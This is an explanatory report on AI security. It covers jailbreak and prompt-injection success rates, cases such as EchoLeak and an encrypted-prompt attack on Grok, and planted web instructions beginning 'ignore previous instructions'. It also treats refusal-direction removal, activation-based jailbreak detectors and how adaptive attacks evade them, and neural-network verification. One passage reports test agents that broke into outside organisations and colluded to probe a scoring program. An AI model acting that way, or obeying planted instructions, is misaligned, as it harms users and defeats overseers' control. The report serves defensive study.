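A competition counts any successful attack, but experts who test safeguards against serious misuse, such as help with biological weapons, usually look for a universal jailbreak. This is a single method that gets a model to answer nearly all the forbidden questions in some area. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that its testers had found universal jailbreaks in every system they had examined, but that finding them had become much harder. For biological misuse, finding one took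 testers about 10 minutes for an earlier model and more than 7 hours for a model released six months later.

Developers now rely on classifiers for this kind of protection. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic describe one classifier that checks what the user sends and another that checks the answer as the model writes it. They trained both on examples that a language model generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking an early version. None found a universal jailbreak that got most of the test questions answered in as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

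The early version also refused too many harmless requests. A later one increased refusals of ordinary requests by only 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7% more computation than the model alone. When Anthropic opened a version to the public for a week in February 2025, four participants passed all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The classifiers had made universal jailbreaks rare and hard to find but had not ruled them out.

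Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, has newer figures for the chance that one attempt gets past a model's safeguards. Attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, both listed in November 2026. Gemini 4 Neon's rate for biological weapons was slightly higher, at 6.2%. The tracker's results also show that such safeguards weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

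### Developers' own figures for prompt injection

Developers publish test results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about 0.05% of the time, and indirect ones 3.77%. According to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that direct attacks on its successor, GPT-6 Sol, succeeded 0.01% of the time, and indirect ones 2.87%, or about once in 35 tries. If the tests were the same, indirect attacks succeeded about a quarter less often against the newer model.

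These figures depend heavily on the choice of test. In OpenAI's own tests of indirect attacks, GPT-5.6's Luna variant did best, with attacks succeeding 2.94% of the time, and Sol did worst. The order is reversed in the benchmark that Schneier quotes, where attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 43.9% of the time against Luna and 20.0% against Sol.

Comparing developers is harder still. VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged* covers what four of them had published by mid-2026. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8 in tool use, coding, computer use and browsing, and showed how some attack success rates rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI published a single score for GPT-5.5, for known attacks on connectors, which link the model to other services. Google published no injection test for its Gemini 3 models. Meta's injection test consisted of tasks from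 AgentDojo, the simulated workplace described earlier.

In Gray Swan's tracker, which applies one test to many models, attackers compromised Gemini 4 Argon, Google's strongest model, 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, the lowest rate of any model tested. The highest rate was 94.3%, for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to iAfrica. Models with public weights were generally more vulnerable.

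OpenAI also tests its models with an automated attacker, trained to find weaknesses that the company can repair before release. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), which describes this attacker, states that the company's latest models already do almost perfectly on common robustness tests. The 0.05% success rate for direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol was measured with attacks written by GPT-Red. A low rate against an attacker that the developer also uses for repairs is weaker evidence of robustness to other attackers, as the nine-round repair of KataGo showed.

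Attacks reused from Gray Swan's competition succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models, according to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026). The Google DeepMind researchers therefore tested whether a better attacker could still succeed. They built one from 16 copies of a language model, working in eight teams of two. The copies could see one another's best attempts and exchange notes, and together they could test up to 320 texts on each target.

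The 100 scenarios paired a user's task with an unrelated action. For example, a user books a tutoring session, and the planted text is meant to make the agent record somebody's blood pressure. Most of these actions were deliberately harmless, because a model might refuse a harmful one without noticing that the instruction came from the wrong source. Individually harmless steps can also add up to an attack, as when someone lists a computer's files, encrypts them and deletes the originals.

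With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, the search succeeded in 34 of the 100 scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon itself, in 90 against Gemini 3.8 Flash, and in 99 against each of three models with public weights. When Kurakin and colleagues counted only the first 150 queries, Argon succeeded against itself in 13 scenarios, while three older Gemini models succeeded against it in none. A developer who had tested with only the older models would have reported that Argon resisted every attack.

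The researchers switched off the defences that surround the Gemini models, so these results do not show how often attacks would succeed against Google's finished products. In a smaller test with those defences on, a different attacker succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash within 25 queries. An older published attack succeeded in 2.

Long runs of failed attacks need similarly careful interpretation. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, discussed a test in which 6,000 attempts on an assistant had failed. If those attempts were independent, the sampling formula given earlier implies with 95% confidence that attempts of the same kind succeed less than 0.05% of the time. Willison thinks training has made prompt injection much harder, but he still advises against using such an assistant where an attack could do irreversible damage,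 because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

### Demonstrations, planted instructions and crimes

Researchers have repeatedly broken commercial products, usually to get them repaired. The best-known case is EchoLeak (listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public register of software flaws), which affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's e-mails and documents. An attacker only had to send an e-mail containing instructions. If Copilot later retrieved that e-mail while answering the user's question, the instructions could make Copilot put confidential data into a web address, which the user's browser would then request without the user clicking on anything. The security company Aim Security found the flaw and reported it to Microsoft, which repaired it in 2025 and said that it knew of no affected customers.

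Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that four research teams published attacks on agents within about ten days in July 2026. One attack planted false material in an agent's memory. Another, by the company Manifold Security, exploited Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Anthropic's model operate a web browser. The extension starts any of nine built-in tasks when the user clicks, but it did not check that the click was real, so any other extension could fake one and make Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. This was an ordinary programming error, and even a model that resisted every adversarial input would have been exposed to it.

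In an August 2026 demonstration, Rony Utevsky of the company Adversa put encrypted instructions and a key on a web page (SC Media, *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts*, 2026). When Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's AI company, summarised the page, it decrypted the instructions and sent the user's personal data to an address the attacker controlled. Researchers believe the safety filters missed the instructions because they read the text without decrypting it. The time-lock theorem of Ball and colleagues relies on the same difference between filter and model, but here a filter could have read the instructions by using the key on the page.

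Grok still leaked data in August, although the researchers had warned of the attack in June. The attack had also worked on Gemini, but less and less often. Townsend, who covered it for SecurityWeek in 2026, writes that the researchers did not know whether the decline was due to new filters, new versions of the model or both.

People other than researchers also plant instructions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes ten texts that the security company Forcepoint found on live web pages in 2026. Some were closer to a nuisance than a crime, such as an instruction for AI systems to credit a certain consultant with the page's content and recommend his services. Others were meant to make an agent delete files or reveal a secret access key. One contained a payment link and complete instructions for sending $5,000.

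Forcepoint's discovery shows that somebody attempted these attacks, but the magazine does not report that any agent obeyed the instructions or that anyone lost money. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for attacking agents this way, but that does not show that the attacks have succeeded either.

The lack of confirmed victims is only weak evidence that few exist. A successful attack may leave the user with a normal-looking answer, as attacks in the 2026 competition had to, and a company that discovers a theft may not be able to trace it to a sentence on a web page. The number of victims could also grow as people give agents access to their money and accounts, because a thief has little to gain from a browser assistant that can only summarise pages.

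### How sophisticated real attackers are

The planted texts that Forcepoint found were crude. Common ones began with phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", and nothing suggests that their writers used gradients, trained an attacking model or ran a long automated search. According to a SecurityWeek headline, Google found in 2026 that malicious prompt injections had become more common but were still unsophisticated.

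Tests on cars also suggest that laboratory results can exaggerate the danger. Most research on fooling road-sign recognition has used models built by academics. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) tried published attacks on commercial systems. Some worked every time against a particular function of a particular system, but few of them worked on other systems. The overall success rate was therefore much lower than the researchers had expected from earlier studies.

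One likely reason is that commercial systems often store a sign in memory after recognising it. To hide a stop sign from such a system, an attacker has to prevent recognition throughout the car's approach, because a single correct reading is enough for the sign to be stored. This memory could instead help an attacker who puts up a false sign, since a single wrong reading might be enough.

Operators can reasonably use this evidence to decide which attacks to prepare for first, but it is much weaker evidence about what would happen if a capable attacker had a strong reason to try. Attackers use crude methods partly because these take little effort and may be good enough, and they could adopt better ones if the crude ones stopped working. The automated attacks that Kurakin and colleagues describe need access to a strong language model and a few hundred queries per target, but no expertise in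 calculus.

### Agents that exceeded their scope without an attacker

In several cases in 2026, agents did things their operators had not permitted, although no outsider had manipulated them. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic had also disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during tests people had set up incorrectly. These were failures of operator control. Screening out hostile inputs would not have prevented them because, in the earlier notation,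 the agents' reachable set R extended beyond the acceptable set S on inputs the operators themselves had supplied.

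## What is understood about why models work and why they fail

The models in the attacks described so far had done well on ordinary inputs. If researchers could explain why, they might also be able to say which kinds of input the models would fail on.

### Networks that can memorise anything

A model generalises if it does well on inputs that were not in its training data. Classical learning theory explained generalisation by limits on what a model can fit. Few sets of fifty points lie close to a straight line, so if a set does, there is probably a real trend. A very flexible curve can pass through any fifty points, so its perfect fit is no evidence of a trend.

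In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested whether this account holds for neural networks. They took a standard set of labelled photographs, replaced the labels with random ones, and trained ordinary image networks on the result. The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, but did no better than chance on new pictures. When trained on the true labels, the same networks fitted the training pictures and also did well on new ones.

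*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that the older theory would have held if something had kept the networks effectively simple. Simple models could not have fit random labels, so their training error would have stayed high. Rademacher complexity, a classical measure, is roughly how well a family of models can fit random labels. For networks that fit them perfectly, this measure is at its maximum, and the resulting guarantee is only that the error is at most 100%.

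According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the experiment showed that explanations based only on a network's architecture are usually too weak, not that networks generalise badly. Many settings of the weights fit the training data but only some of them generalise, so an explanation has to include why training ends up at one that does.

Later work found differences between learning and memorising. Networks tend to pick up simple patterns before they memorise the oddities of individual examples, as *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) recounts. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) repeated the random-label experiment with three types of network and examined the weights. The inner layers had low rank when the labels were true, meaning they acted mainly along a few independent directions, and much higher rank when the labels were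 random.

### The charge of alchemy and the replies

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, said in an award speech at machine learning's leading conference that the field had become alchemy. Alchemists had produced useful things, he said, including glass and medicines, but their theories were wrong. He wanted systems that affect health care and public debate to rest on rigorous knowledge. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, called the comparison insulting and wrong. He replied that engineers have usually built things before anyone understood them, as with the telescope, which came before the theory of optics, and the steam engine, which came before thermodynamics.

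Some researchers now think the generalisation puzzle was never as deep as it looked. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, reproduced it with much simpler models. One was a polynomial with powers of x up to 150, trained with a penalty that was larger for higher powers. This model can fit pure noise perfectly, but if the data lie on a straight line, it finds the line, because using higher powers would increase the penalty without improving the fit. Wilson also used a Gaussian process, a statistical method much older than deep learning, to reproduce the behaviour of Zhang's image networks on noisy labels.

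Wilson calls such a preference a soft inductive bias. The model can represent almost anything, but among the solutions that fit the data it prefers simple ones. Older mathematics can turn this preference into a guarantee. Suppose a trained network h can be compressed to C bits by a method chosen before seeing the data. Then, apart from a small logarithmic term, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$R(h) \le \hat{R}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{C\log 2 + \log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

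where R(h) is the true error rate, R̂(h) is the error rate on the training data and n is the number of training examples.

With 50,000 training pictures and δ = 0.05, a network that compresses to 10,000 bits has a true error rate at most about 26 percentage points above its training error, however many weights it has. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels from ten classes cannot be compressed below about 166,000 bits, because random labels contain no pattern. The bound then exceeds 100% and gives no information. The same formula covers both halves of the random-label experiment. According to Wilson, researchers have used such bounds to get informative guarantees even for language models with billions of weights.

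The preference for simple solutions may not depend on a clever training method. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) considered picking a network at random from all those of a given size that fit the data perfectly. They proved that if a smaller network could also account for the data, the random pick will probably generalise well. This is because the small network corresponds to many nearly equivalent settings of the large one, and these far outnumber the settings that fit the data but generalise badly.

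This is not a finished theory, and Wilson explicitly does not claim that deep learning is fully understood. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that a theory is emerging but call present understanding "primitive". Developers still train networks with methods found largely by trial and error. Like LeCun, Simon and colleagues point to steam engines and aeroplanes as machines that came before the theory explaining them.

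### Explaining training and explaining one model

The guarantee above applies to new inputs from the same source as the training data. It limits the average-case error defined at the start, but not the error under attack.

Research on benign overfitting illustrates how a network can be accurate on average and still be open to attack. A network overfits benignly if it fits all its training data, including the wrong labels, and still does well on new inputs. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes such a network as right at almost all points. It is still wrong at the mislabelled points, because it has fitted their labels. These errors barely affect its average accuracy, but an attacker needs only one of them.

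Simon and colleagues expect their theory of training to resemble the physics of gases, which predicts pressure and temperature without following each molecule. The research they survey mostly describes coarse statistics of training and emphasises accurate predictions about the average case over rigorous bounds on the worst case. They leave the study of individual trained models to mechanistic interpretability, which they compare to biology and which explains a model's behaviour by the computations inside it.

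Simon and colleagues note that researchers who have a model can record its every weight and intermediate result, and that the obstacle to understanding it is complexity. Even a complete theory of training could therefore leave an operator unable to predict what a particular model will do with an input somebody has chosen.

### Why adversarial examples exist

Researchers have proposed several explanations of adversarial examples that lead to different predictions. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed them to models being nearly linear, so that many tiny changes add up as in a linear classifier. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attributed them to patterns in the data that help to predict the label but that a slight change can destroy or imitate. A more recent explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features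 (properties of the input that it represents, such as the presence of fur) than it has dimensions.

| Explanation | Why the same attack fools several models | What should make a model more robust |
|---|---|---|
| Near-linearity | Models trained on similar data learn similar weights | More strongly non-linear computation |
| Useful but fragile features | Similar data contain the same fragile patterns | Training that discards the fragile patterns |
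| Superposition | Similar data lead models to overlap the same features | Enough room to keep the features apart |

Ilyas and colleagues supported their explanation with an experiment. For example, they altered a picture of a dog very slightly until a trained network labelled it a cat, then stored it under the label "cat", though a person would still see a dog. They treated the rest of the training set in the same way, with various labels, so that every picture looked mislabelled to a person. A new network trained on these pictures labelled unaltered photographs correctly far more often than chance.

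The new network must have learned what cats look like from the slight changes, because nothing else in those pictures had to do with cats. The changes therefore contained patterns that also occur in real pictures of cats. On this account, a network that uses fragile patterns has not malfunctioned, because training rewards anything that reduces the average error, and these patterns do. The same patterns can then make a network both accurate and vulnerable, and more ordinary training would not be expected to remove the vulnerability while keeping the accuracy.

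This explanation concerns the data, and superposition is a proposal about how a network represents the patterns in it. Networks appear to represent many features as directions in the space of their activations, the numbers that a layer computes for a given input. A layer that computes 500 numbers has room for only 500 directions at right angles to one another. It can fit many more if they overlap slightly, which works well as long as only a few features are present at a time.

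The overlap causes interference. If feature i is present with strength a_i and has direction v_i, of length 1, then reading off feature j gives

$$a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

The first term is the true strength, and the sum is the interference from the other features. Suppose a feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 200 others. An ordinary input contains few of those 200, and the network can learn to ignore the small interference they add. An attacker who raises all 200 by 0.05 adds 200 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 1 to the reading, as much as if the feature were fully present, although each contributes only 0.005.

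### Testing the superposition explanation

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) first tested the idea in toy models, which compress 100 artificial features into 20 dimensions and then try to reconstruct them. They could adjust the amount of superposition by changing how rare the features were in the training data, because these models pack in more features when the features are rarer. Models with more superposition were more vulnerable, except for a temporary improvement when the features settled into pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training also reduced superposition. Without it, features interfered with one another about twice as much on average.

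In real networks nobody knows the true list of features, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that learn to express a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a long list of candidates. Reconstructing the activations this way should be easier when the layer has less superposition. In ResNet18, an image network, the autoencoders did reconstruct adversarially trained versions more accurately. Adversarial examples also activated more candidate features. In the last stage, pictures altered by projected gradient descent activated 351 on average, compared with 126 for ordinary pictures.

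Gorton and Lewis suspect that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples, but they say they have not shown this. In real networks, they could change robustness and estimate superposition indirectly, but they could not change the amount of superposition to see whether robustness changed.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, made the explanation predict specific attacks. In their artificial task, a network compresses its input with a matrix W and then compares the result with one direction for each label. To push an input from label j to label k, the best small change δ is proportional to

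$$W^{\top}(w_k - w_j)$$

where w_j and w_k are the directions for the two labels. The researchers computed this from the weights and compared it with the changes that projected gradient descent found. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.92 and 0.97. When the network had as many dimensions as labels, and so no need for superposition, none of 1,000 attempts succeeded.

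The theory also predicted when an attack on one network would fool another. When the input features were independent, networks with different random starting weights arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. The rate rose to 98% when correlations between the features forced nearly the same arrangement on every network. Szegedy and colleagues had observed in 2013 that attacks transfer between separately trained networks, and these results explain why, at least for artificial data.

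The match was weaker in image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues tested how well the overlaps between labels predicted an attack's side effects, such as making a truck look more like a ship while turning it into a car. When they forced a ten-label classifier to pass its information through only 2 dimensions, the correlation was 0.89, but the classifier's accuracy was only 59%. With 10 dimensions, accuracy rose to 89% and the correlation fell to 0.16. Strong weight decay, a common training technique that keeps weights small, can compress information in a similar way without a deliberate limit on dimensions. Increasing weight decay raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

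Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but they have not shown that it is necessary. In their view, an attack exploits whichever weakness requires the smallest change to the input. They also think that interference between features may be the main weakness in networks with little spare capacity and a secondary one elsewhere.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training does not always reduce superposition, which is evidence against superposition being the main cause of adversarial vulnerability. They used sparse autoencoders to estimate how many features a layer effectively holds. In small networks trained to distinguish two classes, adversarial training increased this number to as much as double. With ten classes, it often reduced the number, by as much as 60%.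 In ResNet-18 trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the number fell by up to half in early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deepest layers.

Bereska and colleagues think the direction depends on whether a network has spare capacity. If it does, it can add features for defence, while a network already near its limit has to drop some. This might reconcile their results with those of Gorton and Lewis, whose ResNet18 had to distinguish the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a much harder task. But the two groups also measured superposition differently, and Bereska and colleagues warn that autoencoders trained with different settings can give different counts for the same network.

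*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) builds on the explanation of Ilyas and colleagues to propose why superposition falls in some cases. Adversarial training may make a network discard fragile features, leaving fewer to pack in. Elimadi built toy data with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, which stood in for fragile patterns. Adversarially trained models dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every setting reported.

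The experiment's design nearly builds in this result. Weak features had a strength of at most 0.2, while the attacks could change an input by about 1 in total, so an attacker could easily erase or fake any weak feature. Elimadi also reported only the range of settings in which adversarial training had the strongest effect on the number of features. The study shows how fragile features and superposition can fit into one explanation, but nobody has yet confirmed this in a real network.

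### What researchers have found inside language models

The finding most directly relevant to security concerns refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues compared the activations of 13 open chat models on harmful and harmless requests. The difference between a model's average activations on the two kinds of request gave a direction for that model. Removing this direction from the model's activations made it stop refusing most harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. These results show that the direction helps cause refusal.

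The discovery of the refusal direction helped attackers more than defenders, because attackers who have a model's weights can use it to remove refusal permanently. People now share such "abliterated" models openly. The finding also suggested that defenders could detect jailbreaks by measuring how strongly a prompt activates the refusal direction.

Researchers use circuit tracing to try to follow all the steps a model takes from a prompt to an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) built a more readable approximation of the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku and drew graphs of which features influenced which. In one jailbreak, the prompt hid a dangerous word in a puzzle. The model began to answer before it had connected the word with the request, and its tendency to finish a sentence grammatically then helped to keep it going. It refused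 once it reached a new sentence. This explains the failure and suggests what a developer might change.

Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A successful graph shows only part of the computation for one prompt. They chose the prompts themselves, so the method might do worse on prompts from an attacker, who has reason to prefer those that are hard to explain.

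Sparse autoencoders have been less useful for security than many researchers had hoped. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether they help to recognise harmful intent in a prompt (Smith, Rajamanoharan et al., *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, 2025). A linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations, worked almost perfectly, even on prompts unlike its training data. Classifiers that used an autoencoder's features did noticeably worse on the unfamiliar prompts. The team decided to make research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

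A more basic problem is that the autoencoders could miss a dangerous feature, so finding none doesn't show that the model has none. According to Bereska and colleagues, autoencoders can produce features that play no part in the model's computation, and they assume that features are straight directions that contribute independently. Researchers have already found features arranged in circles, which don't fit that assumption.

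### Detectors that read activations

A jailbreak detector needs only a difference between jailbreaks and ordinary prompts, not a full explanation of the model. Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, looked for such a difference in eight open models. They recorded the activations of each layer, summarised each prompt in 20 numbers, and trained a simple classifier to tell the two kinds of prompt apart. The classifier did this well in all eight models, often from the early layers onwards.

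A program then used the classifier to interfere with jailbreaks as they happened, skipping any layer that appeared to contain strong signs of one. On a version of Llama 3.1 8B without its refusal training, this stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks, while 94 of 100 harmless prompts still got a proper answer. Most of the 22 jailbreaks that got through told the model to play a character and repeated the instruction throughout the prompt.

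The count of 78 includes cases where the model produced broken or repetitive text. The test jailbreaks came from the same collection as those in the training data, and none were generated by an optimisation program. The experiment shows that the detector recognises known styles of jailbreak, but not whether it can catch attackers who adapt to it.

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* reports that kind of test on four other detectors that read a model's internal signals. The attackers used the penalty for detection described earlier and had full access to the model and the detector. The researchers set each detector to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts and measured the share of attack prompts that both got a harmful answer and escaped detection. The last row of the table shows the researchers' own detector, MTK.

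| Detector | What it examines | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | Similarity to a refusal direction | 78% | 90% |
| SaP | Whether activations stay inside a "safe" region | 62% | 92% |
| HSF | Activations of the last layer | 48% | 90% |
| GradSafe | Gradients | 50% | 81% |
| MTK | Changes from layer to layer | 17% | 13% |

None of the first four caught any jailbreaks on Vicuna. HiddenDetect raises an alarm when activations resemble refusal, but a jailbreak succeeds by preventing refusal, so an attacker who reduces the resemblance may get closer to both jailbreaking the model and evading detection.

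SaP's failure has a more general explanation. A layer of Llama 2 7B represents each token with 4,096 numbers, called activations, so a detector that measures them along 100 directions misses any change confined to the other 3,996 dimensions. The attacker can change the activations only by changing the text, but needs to find just one text whose activations look harmless along the measured directions.

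The same detectors also flagged harmless prompts containing alarming words, such as a question about Harry Potter's criminal history. HSF flagged 32% of these prompts, yet caught only 38% of jailbreaks that were not designed to evade it. Changing its threshold could reduce one type of error only by increasing the other.

MTK compares a prompt with 1,600 reference prompts, half of them harmless and half malicious. At each layer, it ranks the reference prompts by how closely their activations resemble those of the new prompt, and records the ranks of the nearest harmless ones. Jailbreaks tend to shift between resembling the malicious prompts and resembling the harmless ones from layer to layer, while harmless prompts keep resembling other harmless prompts. MTK flags prompts whose pattern of ranks across the layers is unusual.

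MTK's better figures come from its designers' own test, so they need the same caution as the earlier ones. A ranking changes in jumps and gives an attacker's search no useful gradient, so the designers had to attack a smooth approximation instead. Similar approximations defeated several of the image defences that Athalye and colleagues tested. This test can't establish whether a better approximation of MTK exists.

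### Why one mechanism does not exclude others

A researcher who finds a mechanism has shown that it produces a certain behaviour on certain inputs. Security requires that no permitted input lead to a forbidden output by any route. To prove this from the known mechanisms, the researcher would also have to show that they account for everything the model does on every permitted input. None of the studies above attempts this, and circuit tracing leaves part of the computation unexplained even for a single prompt.

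Understanding the Go program KataGo's weakness with rings of stones did not reveal a later attack that didn't use rings. Weaknesses are even harder to find when someone hides them deliberately, as with the undetectable backdoors described by Goldwasser and colleagues.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the present gaps in understanding models are temporary. He hoped that interpretability methods would improve until they could reliably detect most problems, and suggested that developers might then be able to block all jailbreaks systematically. Simon and colleagues add that a theory of training could give interpretability a firmer foundation.

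Neel Nanda, who led the Google DeepMind team, wrote in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that he does not expect interpretability, or any other method, to give highly reliable assurance about a model. He still values interpretability as one of several layers of protection. An imperfect monitor can catch attacks that other defences miss, and an explanation of one failure can help developers find similar ones.

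The evidence so far fits Nanda's position better than Amodei's hope. But the value of an extra layer of defense depends on whether it fails on different inputs from the existing layers. A monitor that reads the refusal direction may add little to a model's own refusal, because an attack that suppresses refusal can disable both.

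## Guarantees about models and about the systems around them

When a search for attacks fails, a better search might still succeed. Two kinds of guarantee avoid this problem. A mathematical proof about a trained model's weights can cover every input in a stated set, including inputs nobody has tried. Ordinary software around a model can limit what happens when somebody manipulates the model.

### Exact proofs about an aircraft network

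ACAS Xu is a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers first stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, too large to fit comfortably in certified aircraft hardware. They tried replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that take up less than 3 megabytes in total. Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the two speeds. It scores five options, "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

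Testers had run the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters. But the networks accept a continuous range of inputs, so a mistake could lie between the tested points. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a program to rule this out by proving statements about whole regions of inputs.

Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU neurons, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. If it were fixed which of these two cases applied to each neuron, the network would be linear, and a standard algorithm called simplex could check a property quickly. But 300 neurons have 2^300 combinations of cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues proved that checking properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

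Reluplex searches for an input that violates the property. During the search, it lets a neuron's output disagree with its input, and repairs these disagreements one by one. It splits the problem in two, one part for each case, only after repairing the same neuron five times. It also calculates limits on each neuron's values, which often show that only one case is possible. After splits on about 10% of the neurons, these limits often settled all the others. If every branch ends in a contradiction, no violating input exists, which proves the property.

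For example, Katz and colleagues proved that 42 networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations with another aircraft directly ahead. Checking one such property took about five minutes per network, but checking a different property of a single network took 50 hours, and some checks timed out. One check found an input on which a network's advice differed from the original table, and the developers planned to retrain that network. The program also tested robustness around one input, where it found a change of 0.05 that altered the advice and proved that no change of up to 0.025 could do so.

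These checks have since become much faster. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results on all 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. Three programs settled every one, proving that the property held in 139 and finding violations in the other 47.

A proof about an ACAS Xu network covers every situation in the stated region, because the network's whole input is five numbers describing the situation. The proof does not cover the rest of the aircraft, and Katz and colleagues leave it to future work to show that following the networks' advice avoids collisions.

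### Bounds for larger networks

For larger networks, verification programs usually start with bound propagation. They take the permitted range of each input, calculate a range that must contain each value in the first layer, and continue layer by layer to the output. If the correct label's score range is entirely above every other label's, no permitted change can alter the label.

The calculated ranges can be much wider than the real ones. Suppose an input lies between 0.4 and 0.6, two neurons both pass it on unchanged, and the output is the difference between them. The output is always 0, but a program that tracks only each neuron's range calculates an output range of −0.2 to 0.2. Over many layers, such errors can grow until the bounds are too wide to prove anything.

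Better methods track how values depend on one another. A program that stores both neurons as "x" computes x − x as exactly 0. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) explains that one such method can handle linear steps exactly and replaces each non-linear step with a straight line plus a margin of error. The method may still fail to prove a true property, but if the calculation is correct, it never proves a false one.

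The most successful programs in the 2026 competition combine such bounds with splitting. When the bounds are too loose, the program divides the problem into cases, as Reluplex does, and calculates tighter bounds for each.

Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, for instance by penalising it for wide bounds. The table gives the results Ladner and colleagues report for some of the best such networks. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures for which the network gives the right label and a verifier has proved that no permitted change alters that label. TinyImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes. The verifier had 1,000 seconds for each picture.

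| Pictures and permitted change | Network | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Certification greatly reduces ordinary accuracy. The network certified for changes of 8/255 labels 57.19% of pictures correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison. The most robust adversarially trained model in that comparison scored 75.28% under attack at 8/255, more than twice the certified 35.49%. However, a stronger attack could lower the 75.28%, while no attack of the stated kind can lower the 35.49% if the proofs are correct.

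The wide network is more accurate than the standard one at 2/255, but its certified accuracy is lower, and the verifier ran out of time on more than twice as many pictures. Some of those pictures may be safe, but this has not been proved.

Size alone does not prevent verification. One program settled all 18 problems about VGG-16, an image network with 138 million weights. The problems covered changes ranging from a single pixel to the whole picture. The type of network also matters. On 45 problems about traffic-sign networks with weights restricted to +1 and −1, no program proved any network robust. The best program found adversarial examples for 36 and left nine undecided.

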